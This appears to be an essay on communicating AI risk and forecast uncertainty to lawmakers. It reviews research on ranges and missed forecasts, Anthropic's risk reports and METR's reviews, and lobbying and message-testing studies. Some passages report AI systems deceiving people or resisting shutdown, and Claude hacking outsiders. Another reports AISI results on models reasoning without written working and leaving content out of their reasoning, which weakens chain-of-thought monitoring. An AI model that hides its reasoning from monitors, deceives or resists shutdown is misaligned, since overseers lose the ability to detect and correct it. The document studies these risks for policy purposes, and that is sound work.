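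Averages can hide a minority who react badly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies in which 25 to 49 percent of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. If a committee of 25 resembled those samples, two to five members would distrust a witness for giving a range, and they could question her about it.

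A range raised trust in Howe's experiment but not in these. One likely reason is that everybody knows the future is uncertain, so a forecaster who gives a single figure for the next century sounds overconfident. But many people have never considered that the unemployment rate is an estimate, and learning this gives them a reason to trust it a little less. If so, a range would help most with forecasts about AI and would slightly reduce trust in test results, but it is worth giving in both cases.

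### How likely something is, and how good the evidence is

A speaker can give a probability without indicating how well founded it is. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and a second coin, which may be bent, has never been tossed. The best estimate of the chance of heads is 50 percent for both.

Now suppose that each coin comes up heads on eight of the next ten tosses. The estimate for the first coin barely changes, to about 50.3 percent. For the second, someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally plausible should now estimate

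(8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75 percent.

A useful way to tell a committee how good the evidence is would be to say how far the estimate might move after the next few results. Large amounts of evidence can still be bad, for example if the person who tossed a coin many times had bet on the result and nobody was watching.

The UN's climate panel rates the evidence behind a finding separately from the finding's probability. American intelligence analysts have a rule against giving a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that an attack probably won't happen, or that it probably will but the sources are poor.

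METR keeps the two apart in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on its models up to July. It is 186 pages long, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) picks out what had changed since the previous one. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". (A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its makers didn't intend.)

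In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

These judgements are compatible. The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. That is a good reason to call the risk low today, but it will stop being one as the models improve. A legislator who heard only that the risk was low would probably do nothing, while one who heard both judgements might allow the current models and insist on better evidence before allowing the next ones.

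Jurkovic and colleagues also stated the terms of their review at the start. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it made no redactions. Readers can consider this when deciding how much to rely on the conclusions.

In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's earlier claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. That evidence included a staff survey that METR thought was too small and badly framed, and in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Witnesses who agree with a company's conclusion but not with its argument could also tell policymakers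 both things.

By November METR had looked at automated research again, this time with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the missing evidence, but they know that it exists and that it mattered. METR added that much of it was open to several interpretations, so a committee that obtained it in a classified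 briefing might still not get a clear answer.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies heavily on words to express likelihood. Its headings describe one danger as "very unlikely", another as "somewhat unlikely" and a third as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One limitation it lists is that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". This is a verbal admission with no limit on how large the error could be, and that kind seems to reduce trust the most. Anthropic was still right to include it, but it would be more useful if readers also knew how much stronger those capabilities would have to be before the rating changed.

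### When the unlikely thing happens

Even a forecast based on good evidence can miss, because something with a 20 percent chance happens one time in five. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2018) tested how such a miss affects the forecaster's credibility.

In the first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist estimated the chance that the lava would travel 3.5 kilometres. Some participants read that this was "unlikely", some read "20% likelihood", and others read both, with either the word or the number first. They rated how knowledgeable the expert seemed and how much they trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information. They then read that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres, and rated the expert again.

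The expert lost credibility in every group, least after giving only the number and most after giving only the word. When the number followed "unlikely" in brackets, the expert still lost significantly more credibility than with the number alone. A speaker who wants to use both should probably put the number first, because people who had read "20% likelihood (unlikely)" thought the forecast less wrong than people who had read only "unlikely".

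Jenkins, Harris and Lark think that "unlikely" directs people's attention to the event not happening, so they are more surprised when it does. In earlier experiments, people saw a chart of possible flood distances and completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km." They tended to choose a distance longer than any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never".

Two more experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used forecasts about floods and forest fires. When the unlikely event happened, a range of 10 to 30 percent preserved the forecaster's credibility as well as a single figure of 20 percent, and narrowing the range to 15 to 25 percent made no clear difference. Before participants learned the outcome, the form of the forecast had no reliable effect on credibility in any of the three experiments. Using a number or a range therefore does little harm to a forecaster's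 credibility at first, and helps it if the unlikely event happens.

This protection doesn't seem to extend to high probabilities. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, an earlier study by the same team, found that numbers helped only when the forecast probability was low. When a "likely" event failed to happen, the expert lost about as much credibility whichever form the forecast had taken. This is a serious limitation for people who warn about AI. A witness who says there is an 80 percent chance of automated AI research by 2028 may well see that year pass without it, and having given a number probably won't protect her credibility.

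Some loss of credibility after a miss is also perfectly reasonable. Suppose a legislator is 90 percent sure that a forecaster is reliable, so that events she puts at 20 percent happen 20 percent of the time. He thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she badly underestimates dangers and that such events really happen half the time. After one of them happens, his confidence in her should be

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.78.

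His confidence in her should drop from 90 to 78 percent, which is noticeable but hardly a reason to stop listening to her. A miss should lower his confidence more when the forecast was more extreme. If she had given the event a 2.3 percent chance, and the alternative was that such events happen a quarter of the time, his confidence should drop to about 45 percent.

### Forecasts about AI that missed

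In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent probability that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard by solving five of the six problems. The tournament's AI experts were also wrong, though by less, with a forecast of 8.6 percent.

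The institute did well to publish both figures itself when it scored the tournament's short-term forecasts, because anyone who cites its superforecasters can now take the miss into account. The same group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. A mathematics competition doesn't refute that estimate, but it probably depended partly on how fast the forecasters thought AI would improve. A committee that hears the 0.38 percent figure should ask whether the forecasters have changed it since.

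Terence Tao made a wrong forecast about harder mathematics. Zador recounts that on a podcast in October 2026, Tao described the Riemann hypothesis as out of reach for AI at the time and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Levent Alpöge released the proof five weeks later.

Tao is as well qualified to judge the problem as anyone alive, so expertise clearly didn't prevent the mistake. He also seems to have given a year without a probability, so it's impossible to say how wrong he was. He was somewhat unlucky if he thought a proof within a year had a 10 percent chance, but something was badly wrong with his picture of AI if he thought the chance was one in a thousand.

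A forecast that gets the date wrong can still be partly right about other things. In March, Tao thought a solution would probably need either new mathematics or links between areas that nobody had linked before. The proof seems to contain no such new mathematics, but when Zador compared it with four other proofs, it had steps in the most fields (12) and the largest share of links between steps in different fields (29 percent). Zador isn't a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, so this is only a hint that Tao was partly right.

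Tao's advice to put more work into explaining proofs also remained sound, since mathematicians could start on it whether the Riemann hypothesis was settled in 2026 or 2050. A witness who isn't sure of her dates can look for advice that, like Tao's, will still be good if she has the year wrong.

*AI 2027* has had its dates revised in both directions. In December 2025, eight months after publishing the story, its forecasters released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their old one had. They said this was mostly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The following week, the Guardian ran a headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. By November 2026, the forecasters had moved their dates closer again and expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

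A legislator who saw only the headlines might decide that the authors were guessing. But a good forecaster's estimates should move in both directions. Suppose she puts an event at 40 percent and is waiting for a test result that is equally likely to be good or bad. If a good result would raise her estimate to 60 percent, a bad one has to lower it to 20, because the average of her possible future estimates must equal her present one:

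0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40.

A forecaster who expects her estimate to end up higher on average should raise it now. Someone whose forecasts keep moving in the same direction may therefore have an uncorrected bias. Ajeya Cotra seems to have noticed this about her own forecasts, since she put "(again)" in the title of her post about underestimating AI.

The *AI 2027* forecasts are still harder to follow than they need to be, because their milestones have changed as well as their dates. AGI, the full automation of coding and a superhuman AI researcher are different things, so a later date for one doesn't contradict an earlier date for another. The forecasters explain this, but few people who read "2027" in a newspaper will look up the explanation.

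A company can also give Congress a wrong account of something that has already happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including one about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic had written to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence that the model had the wrong goals. The company later walked this back.

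Dario Amodei replied to Calvin publicly and at length. He accepted that some of the examples on the list were mistakes. By Mowshowitz's account, he took responsibility for the letter but thought a company can't expect to avoid every error. That is fair in general, but the letter was about whether people understood why a model had behaved badly, and legislators have to take a company's word on claims like that. If Anthropic had called misconfiguration the most likely explanation and named the evidence that would count against that explanation, it could have updated the letter instead of retreating from it.

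### Revising in public

These experiments and cases suggest a few working rules, though nobody has tested them on legislators.

A forecaster should publish the range with the headline figure and repeat it whenever she repeats the figure. A range that appears only after a miss looks like an excuse. Readers will often drop the range anyway. In a January 2026 post (METR, 2026), one of the main researchers behind METR's time-horizon paper complained that many people overstated the precision of its measurements, even though METR publishes wide confidence intervals. Putting the range in the headline or the first sentence makes it harder to leave out.

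She should also keep a dated record of every forecast in its original wording, with the probability, the resolution criterion and the main reasons. She can add to an old entry but shouldn't change it. Without this record, people tend to remember their own forecasts as closer to the truth than they were, and a critic can quote the worst one as if it were typical.

The record is useful only if someone scores all of it, including the forgotten forecasts, and preferably someone who doesn't work for the forecaster. One simple check is to collect all the events she put at about 20 percent and count how many happened. Out of 20 such events, about four should have. But if the events were independent, anything from one to seven would be unremarkable, so nobody can judge a witness's record from three scored forecasts or a single miss.

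When she changes a forecast, she should say whether she has new evidence, has changed her method or has found a mistake, because readers can't tell from the new number. ai.rud.is points out that Anthropic's August report also contained what it calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade" of an earlier assessment, on chemical and biological weapons. The company had discovered an eleven-month gap in one automated filter's coverage. Such a mistake changes what people should have believed in the past, so it deserves more prominence than an ordinary update.

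The same report contains an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D". Anthropic may have had good reasons for the update, but when a company changes a threshold and reports a new result in the same document, readers can't easily tell whether the risk has changed or only the standard. The company can fix this by also reporting the new result against the old threshold. Similarly, a forecaster who has changed milestones can give a new date for the old milestone.

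A revision sent to a committee could be very short. In this invented example, a forecaster had predicted how many AI-written software changes engineers would be able to explain in a fixed time:

> In March we gave a 70 percent chance that engineers would be able to explain at least half of the sampled changes in 2028. We now say 45 percent, because the score unexpectedly fell from 60 to 52 percent this year. The test and the scoring have not changed. If next year's score is above 58 percent, we will probably return to our earlier estimate.

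A member who dislikes the new figure can see what caused the change and ask the laboratory to check this year's score. The forecaster has said in advance what would make her change her mind again, so if she does, nobody can fairly accuse her of inventing the reason afterwards.

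## How lawmakers and the public respond

Researchers have run few experiments on legislators, and very few of those were about AI. Tests on the general public are more common, but results from one group don't necessarily apply to the other. A survey respondent has nothing at stake when picking a message, while a legislator who signs a statement or backs a bill may have to defend it to voters, colleagues and journalists.

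### Getting a legislator's attention

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. Each office received one of six versions, chosen at random. Some versions told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave facts from experts and a fact sheet. The control version only described the think tank.

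Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting who clicked the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. Their 2023 paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that expert facts raised engagement by 28 percent compared with the control email, and stories by 34 percent. The difference between facts and stories is too small to show that stories work better. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

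These are relative increases, so if 30 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 40 would have responded to a story. Clicking on a link also shows much less commitment than supporting a law.

None of the emails was about superintelligence, and the stories described things that were already happening. A researcher who warns that people will be unable to follow future AI systems has no case like Robert Williams's to describe. The closest available example is a test or an incident involving a current system.

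### Changing a legislator's position

Adam Zelizer went further and measured which bills legislators supported. In 2015, as a doctoral student, he worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators in a southern state who were interested in veterans' affairs. He told Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and gave about 75 legislators four briefings each, chosen at random. The legislators got a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion. One bill would have stopped students in military training from running out of scholarship money before they graduated.

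In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), legislators who heard a briefing on a bill were 60 percent more likely to cosponsor it. Briefing 20 legislators on a bill gained it about one extra cosponsor. One briefing pointed out a drafting flaw in the bill, and legislators who heard it became less likely to support that bill. This suggests that they were using the information and weren't just being friendly to the intern who briefed them.

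The briefings also widened disagreement, because they won over legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who were unlikely to. These bills were fairly uncontroversial and few people had lobbied for or against them, so 15 minutes of research could make a difference. Legislators who have already heard from AI companies and their critics may be harder to persuade.

Most people who warn governments about AI don't work for a legislature. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether outside advocates could have the same effect as a staffer. In one experiment in the same southern legislature, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, while a legislative staffer gave the same information to other legislators. The table shows how often legislators cosponsored a bill and the estimated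 effect after adjusting for differences between the bills.

| Who gave the briefing | Cosponsored the bill | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% | – |
| Outside advocate | 13.5% | −1.2 points |
| Legislative staffer | 26.7% | +4.0 points |

The staffer's estimated effect is much smaller than it appears in the raw figures, because he happened to get two unusually popular bills. In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists sent information to around 200 legislators in a northern state and asked them to tweet their support. The information made no detectable difference.

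Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of facts from lobbyists but will use the same facts from a neutral staffer. This is plausible, but their comparison is weak evidence for it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the staffer's effect is about −2 to +10 points, so chance could explain the whole difference between the staffer and the advocate. Zelizer's earlier experiment is better evidence that staff can persuade legislators. Four experiments with similar results support the finding that outsiders have little effect, although none was about AI.

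In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) gave local and state policymakers established expert findings on three disputed policies. The policymakers shifted their beliefs and preferences toward the evidence, even when it was awkward for their own party. This is more hopeful than Zelizer's result about widening disagreement, but Lee measured survey answers, which carry less political risk than putting one's name on a bill.

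Lee also used findings that experts had settled. If the result carries over to AI, it should help a witness most with statements that few experts dispute, for example that developers can't read most of what goes on inside their models. It gives her less reason to expect agreement on the probability of extinction, because experts themselves disagree about it.

Party may also matter more now than it did when these researchers collected their data. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and received answers from 129, only about 2 percent of those they contacted. They also studied AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022, but not bills that failed, some of which party disputes might have killed. They found broad support from both parties, partly because legislators deferred to academics and other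 experts whom neither side saw as partisan. Agreement became harder to reach as proposals grew tougher and lobbying more organised.

### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, has published an unusually detailed record of its meetings with lawmakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave in the UK between September 2024 and February 2026. She met parliamentarians themselves in 126 of them and only their staff in the other 14. About 42 percent of the briefings were with members of the House of Commons, 35 percent with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

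Most of the parliamentarians briefed knew little about AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), an earlier account of roughly the first 70 briefings, estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Members of the Commons typically had three to five staff, many of whom spent their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords had none. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that if a company was building something too dangerous, its board would stop it.

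Parliamentarians were also very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer programmed them to. A witness who starts with a forecast of superintelligence may therefore be talking to people who still think programmers write all of a system's behaviour.

ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a short statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies backed the 2023 warning about extinction, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Several staffers and members of the Commons had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But about one in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers signed, and by February 2026 the statement had more than 100 supporters.

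García Martínez writes that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and some people whom ControlAI had never contacted got involved. Meanwhile, a growing number of constituents were using the group's website to email their representatives. Because of these other influences, it would be wrong to divide 100 by 140 and conclude that the briefings persuaded over 70 percent of the people who had one.

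This is a campaign's own record, with no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the supporters would have signed after reading a letter or seeing a news story about AI instead. García Martínez does sensibly judge a meeting by what parliamentarians do afterwards rather than by what they say, because they are too polite to admit that it wasted their time.

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted the presenter to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian said they could go home "very aware" and still not know. The presenter now brings up possible next steps earlier. This is only one anecdote, but it points to a problem that a survey of the public would miss, since members of the public don't have to set a committee's agenda.

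### Which messages the public prefers

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and communications organisations, tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about existential risk came last.

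This method forces people to choose, so it ranks messages well, but it doesn't show whether people found the lowest-ranked message unconvincing or just less convincing than the others. The ranking also depends on how well written the three messages on each theme were. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one line about an AI therapist. Without that line, its average would have been zero, meaning people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. The paper's summary says existential risk did worst across all demographic groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

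The winning theme doesn't necessarily lead to action either. In focus groups, people cared a lot about losing their jobs to AI but rarely thought of it as a political problem. Many saw retraining as their own responsibility. Menon and Zhang similarly found that reading about job losses made people more concerned without changing the policies they wanted.

### Fear and hope

Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* compared frightening warnings about extinction with fairly hopeful ones. The experiment, run with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford, was funded by Lightspeed Grants. One group read an article that focused on the dangers of AI, one read about promising ways to reduce them, and one read an article that moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of the articles.

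The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high," compared with 2 percent of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, but people found it less credible than the other articles.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among people who had read the hopeful article, though the differences could be due to chance. Roniger's analysis suggests that the hopeful article increased support partly by making people think regulation would work, which fits the parliamentarian's question about what to do. However, Roniger used only one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles could explain the results. She also tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and says it is hard to draw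 solid recommendations from the study.

### Starting with present problems

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving to emerging problems and then possible catastrophes, and ending with specific government measures.

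In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script instead described the break-in at Hugging Face. Most people had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that a future catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

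The real incident may well have made the difference, but Engagious also acknowledged in the second script that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. No group heard the same material in a different order, so the tests don't show that starting with present problems helps. Engagious also doesn't state how many people took part or who paid for the tests.

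In the first round, people supported all six proposed measures, including government testing and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This result is probably more useful to a legislator. A witness who wants such measures may not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause human extinction.

### An evening at Harvard

Surveys usually give people a few sentences to react to, but at a Harvard event in March 2026, people listened to the argument for about an hour. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk. He then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before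 and afterwards.

Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent bracket to the 60 to 80 percent bracket. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, a smaller change than the median suggests, and more than half of the audience didn't change their answer.

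| Knew about the argument before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views the most, as one would expect if they were hearing the argument for the first time, but they may also have been the most willing to go along with the speaker. Nobody surveyed a similar group that didn't attend, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. The audience had also chosen to come, and 93 percent already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement before the event, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. If 80 to 85 percent of parliamentarians are only somewhat familiar with AI, they may know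 about as much as the newcomers did, but they didn't choose to attend the talk.

### AI experts

Legislators often ask AI researchers whether a warning is credible, so it matters whether such warnings persuade the researchers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, mostly academics, who rated nine statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". They then spent a few minutes reading one of four texts and rated the statements again. The texts included an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid account of the near future, and an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention extinction.

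Afterwards the researchers were slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and the four readings had similar effects. Field suggests that experts have settled views of AI, either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't, and may be defensive about them. A simpler explanation is that most of them learned nothing new from a few minutes of reading. The survey could also have missed a real effect, since only 87 people, about 22 for each text, got past the reading. Ninety percent of the people Field emailed didn't take part.

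Many of the experts didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. For instance, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable systems will tend to pursue certain aims, such as protecting themselves, whatever their main goal. Those who knew the term were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks. Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, and recommends explaining the basic concepts first. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Even that may partly reflect the fact that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, which Field had also attended.

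### Why extinction can come last and still win signatures

Extinction did worst in the message test with the American public, but more than 100 British parliamentarians signed a statement about it. These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the Americans were responding to test messages, while the parliamentarians were adding their names to a statement.

A theme can come last in a message test and still win a respectable number of signatures. Suppose, using invented figures, that a message about jobs would persuade 50 people in 100 to sign a petition, the next four themes would persuade between 40 and 48, and extinction would persuade 33. Extinction would rank last but still persuade one person in three, the same share as in ControlAI's early briefings.

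The parliamentarians had also agreed to a meeting, and García Martínez doesn't report how many ignored her emails. If one in ten of those she invited had accepted, a third of those who accepted would be only about one in thirty of everyone invited. The UK has roughly 1,700 parliamentarians, counting the Lords and the devolved legislatures, so 100 supporters are about 6 percent. A message about extinction could be unpopular in Parliament too and still have that many supporters.

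The statement was easier to sign because its first sentence reports what eminent people have said, which a supporter can defend without explaining how AI would kill anyone. García Martínez found that if she simply said that AI poses an extinction risk, parliamentarians were likely to ask "How so?" When she showed them the list of people who had signed the 2023 warning, they read through the names, and some remarked that even Bill Gates had signed.

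In the dial tests, warnings from company bosses didn't convince American conservatives, which is a reason for caution about relying on other people's authority. Some British parliamentarians also suspected the bosses of hyping their products. García Martínez replies by pointing to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks. Scientists without a stake in the companies may be better to cite than chief executives, although nobody has compared the two directly.

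Meeting in person probably helped too, since García Martínez could answer questions for 45 minutes. But the veteran in Camp and colleagues' experiment also met legislators face to face and had no detectable effect on which bills they supported. One difference is that cosponsoring a bill commits a legislator to its details and costs, whereas ControlAI's statement doesn't specify what the binding regulation should contain. ControlAI also kept going for over a year, while legislators' colleagues and constituents added to the pressure. In an earlier study that Camp and colleagues mention, a phone call from an interest group didn't win legislators' support for its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

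ControlAI could test how much its briefings matter by randomly splitting the parliamentarians who agree to meet into two halves, briefing one immediately and the other three months later. Just before the second round of briefings, it would count how many in each half had signed. The result would probably understate the effect, because parliamentarians who had been briefed would talk to those who hadn't. In Zelizer's experiments, the effect on a briefed legislator's officemate was about 60 percent as large as the effect on the legislator.

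### Where there is evidence and where there is none

The table gives the best evidence on how each audience reacts to each form of message. "Strong" means a large randomised experiment that measured real behaviour. "Moderate" means an experiment with a serious limitation, such as testing messages on a different subject or measuring only survey answers. "Weak" means a very small sample or no proper comparison group. None of these studies tested a warning that AI will be beyond human understanding, so even the strong results are only indirect evidence of how people would react to one.

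| Form of message | Lawmakers | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | About one in three of the first 70 backed a statement naming extinction, according to García Martínez (weak) | Extinction came last of six themes for Trippenbach and colleagues; Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about it did not distract people from present harms (moderate) | Short readings made no clear difference for Field (weak) |
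| Numerical forecast | None on AI; Friedman and colleagues found that numbers made national security professionals more cautious (moderate) | Nearer dates did not raise support for policies, according to Menon and Zhang (moderate) | None known |
| Scenario exercise | None known with a comparison group | None known | A vivid near-future account made no clear difference for Field (weak) |
| Test result | None known | None known | None known |
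| Story about a real event | 34 percent more engagement for Schiff and Schiff (strong for attention, nothing on positions) | A hacking incident made catastrophe more believable, according to Engagious (weak) | None known |
| Expert facts | 28 percent more engagement for Schiff and Schiff (strong for attention); about one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed by Zelizer (moderate, not about AI) | None known | None known |
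| Admission of uncertainty | None known | A best and a worst case raised trust in climate scientists, and a mention of unpredictable effects cancelled the gain, according to Howe and colleagues (moderate) | None known |

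## Writing the briefing note and attaching a decision to it

A witness who has to write a complete warning must put it together from what researchers have learned about the parts. Suppose she is writing to a member of the California legislature, and her first draft is a single sentence:

> AI will soon be beyond human comprehension and we will lose control.

Almost every word needs work.

| Words | Problem |
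|---|---|
| "AI" | Covers spam filters as well as the most capable models |
| "will" (twice) | Gives no probability |
| "soon" | Sets no date |
| "beyond human comprehension" | Could mean any of the five incomprehensibility claims |
| "and" | Suggests that losing control follows from not understanding, without giving a reason |
| "we" | Could be the company's engineers, the government or everyone |
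| "lose control" | Names no event that would show it had happened |
| (nothing after "control") | Leaves the legislator with nothing to do |

### Choosing what to claim

She can repair the draft by looking at the evidence first and then asking what it supports. On 2 December 2026, AISI published new results on how well people can monitor AI models. Monitors can read a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down, so AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The highest estimate for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

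The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. This may be more worrying than the mathematics result, but the models were following instructions, and AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. She uses the mathematics result because it takes less explaining.

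It supports the claim that people are losing one way of following a model's reasons. That claim is much weaker than "beyond human comprehension", and it isn't evidence that anyone will lose control. If she believes this will happen, she shouldn't hide it, because a legislator who finds out later will wonder what else she left out. She can say so when they meet and explain that her request makes sense either way. In the note, it would be a second claim needing its own evidence.

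### The finished note

In this example, AISI's result and the description of California's law are real. The forecast and the six months are invented.

> Written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard. Companies watch for dangerous behaviour by AI models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out, but the most capable models can now solve harder problems without writing any. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier result was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates. If the Institute repeats the test, we are 80 percent confident that the best result by the end of 2027 will be between 60 and 240 minutes. We do not know whether models can plan a harmful act, such as a break-in, without writing anything down,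 and mathematics may be a poor guide. Testing this directly would take about six months. California already requires large AI developers to publish a report with each new model. We ask you to sponsor an amendment in 2027 requiring the report to include how hard a problem the model can solve without written reasoning, measured by a method that outside testers can repeat. The state could then judge whether companies can keep relying on written reasoning.

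The paragraph on what she doesn't know begins with an open-ended admission. Admissions of that kind seem to lower trust, so she follows it with the test that would reduce the uncertainty. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) supports the admission, since it describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

The note gives the 40-minute figure but not the success rate. She should put the rate on a second page, with the number of problems and the other test conditions, and have that page ready in case a staffer asks.

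### Matching the request to the claim

This note leaves its request to the last paragraph, so it would be slow to answer the British parliamentarian who interrupted a briefing to ask what he could do. The witness should choose her request well before writing that paragraph, because it determines which evidence she needs.

Even when people can't read a system's workings or follow its reasoning, the developer usually knows more than the government, so the natural request is disclosure. A company can report how much its model does without written reasoning, whether a new training method has made this worse, and what it monitors instead. The billions of numbers that make up the model would be useless to a regulator. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a government might care because, if a model writes down a worrying intention,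 someone can step in before it acts.

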